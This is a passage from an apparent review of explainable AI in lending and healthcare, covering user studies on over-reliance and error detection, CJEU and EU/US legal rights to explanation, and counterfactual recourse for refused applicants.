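| Correct decisions | 76 | 84 |

Her accuracy rises by eight points, although she catches fewer of the model's errors. She would have done even better, with 90 correct decisions, if she had followed the model every time. This problem is more extreme in a study that shows people only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but the advice in its cases was always correct, so more agreement could only raise accuracy.

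Researchers often don't measure reliance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 24 studies that measured how well people understood a model's behaviour, but only two that measured their willingness to rely on the model.

People miss errors even when they can see the model itself, so unfaithful explanations can't be the whole cause of over-reliance. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants. All the models made the same predictions, but only some participants could see how their model worked. Those who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.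 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the participants had too much information to take in. Even a readable model therefore needs a reader with time to study it, such as an auditor.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect doctors from a biased model. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians in 13 US states reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed the first two cases without help from a model, to give a baseline for each clinician.

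Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. With a systematically biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points below the baseline, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The explanations did show that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

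These explanations revealed the same kind of shortcut that developers look for in saliency maps. But acting on them took much more work than accepting the prediction, because a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realise that this was a reason to distrust the prediction, and then make the diagnosis without the model's help.

Ordinary people also have trouble using saliency maps to understand errors. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) asked 150 online workers to guess which wrong label a model had given an image. Showing them visual explanations lowered their average accuracy by roughly 10%.

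### Errors that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations can also make people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. This may happen when the explanation makes an error easy to check. A loan officer can check a debt of 10 against a bank statement in a minute, but to judge whether an attribution of −0.4 for that debt is reasonable, she would have to know how similar borrowers had repaid.

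Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, compared errors of both kinds in a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions. An approval and one refusal were correct. The other three refusals were wrong for different reasons:

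- Wrong entry: the algorithm's data listed a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- One feature only: the algorithm looked at debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000.
- Missing feature: the algorithm failed to consider important information, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined parts of the first two, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows how many people judged correctly, and how many felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

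| | All data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| One feature only | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Missing feature | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Whichever explanation they saw, more than nine in ten people caught the wrong entry, because they only had to compare two statements about the same fact. To catch the other errors, they had to decide that the algorithm's reasoning was bad, and more detail about that reasoning made them less likely to do so. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is a good rule, but they didn't design the experiment to test this.

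Participants also could not confirm the last two errors. The researchers counted the refusals as wrong because they predicted that these applicants would keep up their payments, but a real lender might have had other reasons to refuse them. The overall ranking also depends on the mix of errors. If wrong entries had been the only errors, the list of features used would have ranked slightly above the list of all data.

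The result for wrong entries supports Huang and Grote's suggestion that banks show people their records. The applicant whose debts a clerk mistyped could check the figure without knowing anything about the model.

Explanations can help with harder judgements as well. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. In some tasks both the readers and the model were wrong at first, and the explanation for the model's wrong answer led the readers to the right one. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied Bayesian optimisation, in which a program suggests which settings to try next. Explanations improved people's performance and understanding, with no sign of over-reliance. This may be because people can often test such a suggestion by trying it, whereas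 a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

### Choosing a next step

Refused applicants also have to decide what to do next, and counterfactuals seem suited to helping them. Budde and colleagues cite studies in which people found counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important features, especially after an unfavourable decision. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual images did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

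*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested whether counterfactuals lead to better choices. Online participants acted as careers advisers to students whose internship applications had failed. A model had scored each student on four skills, and the adviser could choose up to four courses, each raising one skill by one level. Advisers earned a larger bonus if the student could reapply successfully sooner.

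Some rejection letters gave a counterfactual, meaning the skill levels that would have been enough. Others gave reason codes, a list of the skills that had counted most. The model had no data on the course timetable, so in some tasks, choosing courses based on the letter would take three semesters when a different choice would have worked in two.

Letters with reason codes and letters with a counterfactual led to similar rates of success. But when the timetable conflicted with the letter, students whose advisers had counterfactuals succeeded later. Most of these advisers focused more on getting the student accepted than on speed. Offering two counterfactuals raised the success rate above that of reason codes, but students still succeeded later when the timetable conflicted with the letter. Adding how important each skill was to the reason codes made no significant difference. Participants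 nevertheless liked reason codes least in all three experiments.

Suppose the refused borrower learns that an income of 34 would have been enough, but she can't work more hours because she looks after a child. Repaying 2 of her debt would also work, but the letter doesn't mention it. A list of reasons that included debt might lead her to consider repayment, though it wouldn't tell her how much to repay. The test here also favored reason codes, because the model was linear and improving any of the four skills could help. Cheon and colleagues found that with other models, every feature on such a list may be useless to the applicant.

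People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to what they do with them. The advisers disliked the letters that sometimes helped them more, and Belton's participants were most confident with the explanations that led to worse judgements. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites research in which a system's perceived explainability was closely related to trust but only modestly to accuracy. Perceived fairness is also a weak measure, because an explanation can make a wrong refusal seem fair. Evidence on how explanations affect perceived fairness is mixed. Belton and colleagues cite an experiment with 160 people in which the type of explanation affected how fair a decision seemed, and another study in which it mattered less than the situation being decided.

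### Hypothetical loans and real refusals

None of these experiments followed people whom a lender had actually refused. Belton's participants imagined they were the applicant, and Upadhyay's advised invented students. *GAM Coach* (2023) tested an interactive recourse tool on 41 US online workers in a lending scenario, and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asked 41 people to evaluate counterfactuals in credit scenarios. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) used a fictional lending task to compare ways of asking people for their preferences. Ma and Rundensteiner (2024) note that researchers have done little user testing to find out which of the many counterfactual methods helps most.

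Real applicants might do better than Belton's participants because they know their own finances and have more to gain from finding an error. They might also do worse. Belton's participants knew that the algorithm made mistakes, earned money for correct answers and could challenge a decision with one click, while a refused borrower may assume that the lender is right and would have to spend time on an appeal.

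Errors were also far more common in the experiment, where three of the four refusals were wrong, than they are likely to be at a lender. If 20 of 1,000 refusals were due to wrong entries, and people challenged 92% of these and 6% of the correct refusals, as they did when they saw all the data, the lender would receive about 18 justified challenges and 59 unjustified ones. Reviewing 77 files to correct 18 mistakes seems reasonable, especially as applicants can point to the entry they dispute.

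A lender could find out how real applicants behave by sending different letters to randomly chosen groups. It could then compare how many people in each group report a wrong entry, appeal successfully, or get a loan when they reapply.

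## What the law requires and whether an explanation supports a challenge

Many countries require lenders to tell refused applicants something about why they were refused. In the European Union, the oldest of three such duties comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on the question in a case about a phone contract.

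### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances too weak. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, which wasn't enough for her to understand how it had arrived at her score.

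That decision was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, concluded that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new. CK challenged this too, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert said it would have to give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

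CK had good reason to want a check because the information the agency gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let them exercise their rights to give their view of the decision and to contest it, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A company can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation, and it can't refuse to explain because its model is too complicated.

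The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. It didn't require this kind of explanation, and a single counterfactual may not be enough, because the person must also be able to understand which of her data the company used. The refused loan applicant wouldn't learn from "An income of 34 would have been enough" that the lender also considered her debts and her years in the job. A letter that gave the amount needed for each of the three would come closer to meeting that requirement.

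The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement. If a lender sends an explanation based on a surrogate that misrepresents its model, it hasn't described the procedure it applied, however clear the explanation is. A lender with a readable model has an easier task. Its three-term formula isn't complex, so the lender could probably send it with a sentence about each feature.

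People can check their data without Article 15(1)(h), because the opening words of Article 15(1) give them access to the data. The CJEU confirmed that this access must let them make sure the data are correct. The applicant whose debts a clerk mistyped could use this right to ask for her record.

Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

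The ruling came more than five years after CK had won her first case, and the CJEU only interpreted the law. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court has to decide the dispute. Few people would litigate for years over €10 a month, so the ruling will help most if companies change their practice without being sued. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services to make its members aware of the duty.

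### When a score counts as the decision

The right in Article 15(1)(h) mainly concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In a case that the CJEU decided in 2023, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse almost everyone whose score is too low.

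Their main reason was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to disclose its information about the score, and the bank, which would have that duty, generally wouldn't have the information.

The ruling also affects whether agencies may produce such scores at all. The GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. The prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

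The CJEU didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores, the score clearly determines the outcome. If its staff read the files and approve 40 of the 100, the score's role is less clear, and the agency may not have to give those people an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). But a bank can't avoid the rule just by adding a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the score.

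### Three European rights compared

Two newer laws cover some decisions that the GDPR may not cover. The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws that implement it. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, provides a right to an explanation.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
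|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content | The procedure and principles applied, and the consequences for the person | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
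| Remedy | A person at the company must get involved, hear the applicant's view and let her contest the decision | The applicant can give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision | None in the article itself |

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) points out that the directive has a much lower threshold than the GDPR. The duty applies whenever automated processing plays some part in the assessment, so a lender can't avoid it by having a loan officer make the final decision. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances, so an applicant who learns that the lender used her social network contacts could object on that ground alone. But the directive doesn't cover mortgages.

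The directive does not define the "logic" of an assessment. Górski treats rulings on the GDPR as a guide, because the two laws use similar language. If courts agree, the CJEU's standard from the phone case will apply to ordinary consumer loans, including those a person approves or refuses with a model's help.

Article 86 offers the least to someone who wants a different decision. Sovrano and colleagues describe its explanation as a way to help people use other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. If no other law gives a rejected job applicant such a right, they may learn exactly why the employer rejected them but be unable to make it reconsider. The other two laws give people a review, though neither guarantees a different result.

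### Whether the AI Act's right already applies

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with exceptions. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems, start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside those sections. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, whatever the amendment didn't postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, so on the plain wording people already have the right in Article 86.

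A deployer could dispute this because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. On that reading, no system listed in Annex III will legally be high-risk until December 2027. But Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and lawmakers could have added Article 86 to the exceptions if they had wanted to delay it. This second argument seems stronger, but only a court can settle the point. Summaries such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describe the obligations for high-risk systems as postponed, so deployers could easily assume that Article 86 has been postponed too.

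Even if the right applies, many people won't know they have a reason to use it. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists this duty, which belongs to the postponed part of Chapter III, as having a grace period. Until December 2027, a job applicant may be entitled to an explanation of an AI system's role even though that article doesn't yet require the employer to mention the system.

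For consumer loans the dispute may hardly matter. Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that the directive takes precedence in credit scoring. The words "to the extent" may still let Article 86 fill gaps, for example if a lender's explanation covered the assessment but not the AI system's role in the final decision. The dispute matters more for people whom an employer, a college or a welfare office has turned down.

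### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US federal law, has long required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender can't merely say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty and couldn't pick the closest reason on a standard form if it wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from the statute.

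The applicant with the mistyped debts might receive the reason "debts too high for income". She would then know to check her debts, but not that the lender thinks she owes 10. The Act also doesn't entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people dispute mistakes in their credit reports, but it wouldn't help her if the clerk made the mistake on the lender's own form.

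States can add duties of their own. Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Errors that a counterfactual can expose

Whether a counterfactual like the one the CJEU suggested helps people contest a decision depends on what went wrong.

The simplest case is a decision based on wrong data. The applicant whose debts a clerk mistyped would notice the mistake if the lender told her that debts of 8 would have been low enough, but not if it sent only her nearest counterfactual, which concerns her income.

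A letter that gives the required amount for every feature would reveal any single error that cost her the loan, but it might not reveal two errors that did so together. Suppose her record lists an income of 30 and debts of 10, but she really earns 32 and owes 9. Her true score is 3.2 − 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.0, so the lender should have approved her. According to the letter, she needed an income of 34, debts of 8 or 3.33 years in the job. She meets none of these conditions, so nothing in the letter looks wrong to her. If the lender had sent her the record instead, she would have found both mistakes. Huang and Grote recommend checking the record for outdated entries too.

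A computational error is harder to find. Suppose the lender's program multiplies debt by 0.3 instead of 0.2. An applicant with an income of 36, debts of 10 and two years in the job should score 3.6 − 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.2, but the program gives her 1.2 and refuses her. It reports that she would have needed an income of 44. That is true of the faulty program, but she cannot know that a correct one would have approved her. Her record is accurate, so checking it won't help.

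The wrong formula in Huang and Grote's example is easier to detect, because the applicant can calculate the figure herself. Suppose a bank requires monthly debt payments to be less than 30% of gross income. A woman pays 1,000 out of 4,000, or 25%, but the software divides by her take-home pay of 3,000 and gets 33%. If the bank tells her that a ratio below 30% would have been enough, she can calculate her own and see that she already qualifies. She has no similar way to detect an error in the model's weights. A data protection authority could find such an error, because the GDPR lets authorities demand all the information they need, including a formula too complex to count as an explanation.

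Sometimes the data and the computation are both right, but the model's pattern doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If the model is right for 95% of people, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5%. The counterfactual "If you were not vegan, we would not have predicted a high risk" is what he needs, because it shows which pattern to challenge. But he has to receive that counterfactual rather than one about his age or sleep, and know enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't fit him.

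Proving discrimination also requires the right counterfactual, and often further evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that better test results would have got him an interview. He would then have to show that his condition lowered his results but didn't affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. The same counterfactual would not be enough for an applicant who had the same results but no such reports.

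They also argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual about a forbidden characteristic, even if it isn't the nearest one. A rejected applicant may have needed only one more year of experience, but he has grounds for complaint if he would also have been accepted had he been white. Ruling out discrimination also requires checking combinations of characteristics, because a model might accept a white man but reject a Black man, a white woman and a Black woman with the same record. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to try, and ten give 1,023.

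The last type of error is an unsuitable target, which means that the model predicts the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention models that use health costs to stand in for health needs, although sick people who get little care also have low costs. Such a patient might learn from a counterfactual that higher past bills would have got her into a care programme, which sounds odd enough to raise questions. But if a lender's model predicts how much profit a borrower will bring instead of whether she will repay, she couldn't tell that from "An income of 34 would have been enough". Huang and Grote treat an unsuitable target as a problem of justification, so the developers and the deployer must show that the target is suitable. An applicant could perhaps still use the GDPR to ask what the score measures, since that seems to be one of the principles behind the score.

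### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals, to stop deployers from sending only ones that reveal nothing, a practice Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. An applicant could enter a limited number of altered versions of her application and see what the model would decide for each. Behm could test whether a better personality score would have changed the outcome, and then whether a different race would have.

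This would work very well for wrong data. The applicant needs only one query, with her true income, debts and years in the job. If the model approves that application, she knows that her record contains a mistake and that the mistake caused the denial. The test also reveals the two combined errors that the letter didn't. But it can't reveal an unsuitable target, or a computational error, since the same faulty program answers her query.

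Deployers have to limit the number of queries because the answers, like other counterfactuals, could reveal the model or private information about other people. But a yes or no reveals much less than an exact counterfactual. If the applicant knows that the income she needs is one of 32 whole numbers, she can find it in five queries by repeatedly halving the range. Finding three such thresholds would take about 15. A lender could therefore allow one person several queries at little risk, although a group of applicants could pool theirs.

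A person allowed only a few queries has to decide what to test. Huang and Grote suggest starting with the most plausible errors or spreading the queries over different kinds of feature. They admit that many people won't know which facts about themselves matter, so they propose publishing summaries of the features a model relies on most and providing case workers who know the model, the law and earlier complaints. A case worker who heard about Behm's medical history could have suggested testing the personality score.

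Case workers cost money, and knowledge of the model may mostly help people who are already well placed to exploit it. Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion from such drawbacks. Huang and Grote report that Karlan and Kugelberg deny a right to explanation, and that Taylor would instead assess a model's effects on society. Grote and Paulo have argued for independent institutions that establish whether models are safe, much as regulators do for medicines. Critics also call it a double standard to demand more openness from algorithms than from human officials.

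Huang and Grote reply that all these alternatives leave individuals with nothing they can do for themselves. The reply is convincing for errors in one person's record, which no assessment of the whole model would find. It is weaker for computational errors and unsuitable targets, which affect many people at once. An independent institution is much better placed to find these than an applicant with ten queries.

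### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

Górski also thinks current explanations fail the people they are meant to protect, but for a different reason. Attributions and formulas are designed to meet developers' needs. A borrower who reads that her age contributed 40% to a refusal can do little with that number. A lender that sends such figures complies with the law only on paper, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

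Górski's alternative is for lenders to justify a refusal as a judge justifies a verdict, by stating the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that leads from them to the decision. Philosophers call this the context of justification. They distinguish it from the context of discovery, the mental process that led to the decision, which judges aren't expected to describe. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert has decided, and a bank likewise shouldn't be able to give only a score as its reason.

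Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning. Officials relied on automated risk assessments that contributed to discrimination against families, and could give no reason beyond the computer's answer. Under European guidelines on automated decisions, companies should already provide something close to a justification by saying which categories of data they use, why those data are relevant, how they build a profile and how they use it in the decision. National courts have often accepted less. An Amsterdam appeal court, for example, required only the overall weights of the factors, not their role in the individual case.

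The evidence that technical explanations confuse people is weaker than the argument makes it seem. Much of it comes from studies by Górski and colleagues in which lawyers didn't know how to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP. These studies tested lawyers rather than borrowers, and part of the work used highlighted passages of legal text, which are harder to interpret than a sentence about income. In the UK credit experiment by Belton and colleagues, most participants could use a simple list of data to catch a wrong entry.

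The CJEU's ruling partly supports Górski, because it rejects bare formulas and ties the explanation to the right to contest. But it also requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied, which a justification doesn't have to do. A bank could refuse someone because of a model's output, look for a respectable reason afterwards, and put it in a persuasive letter. Jacovi and Goldberg saw this danger in explanations that are plausible but not faithful. The danger would grow if language models wrote the letters, which Górski considers possible in principle if the lender adds rules to guard against invented facts.

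The two approaches expose different errors. To justify refusing the loan applicant, the lender might write that its policy limits debts to a quarter of income, and that she owes 10 on an income of 30. She would see immediately that the figure for her debts is wrong, which she might not learn from a counterfactual. The lender would also have to defend the policy, so a justification could expose an unsuitable target. But if the model had lowered her score for being a woman, the letter could leave that out and still be accurate about her debts. To find out, someone would have to change only her sex in the application and run the model again.
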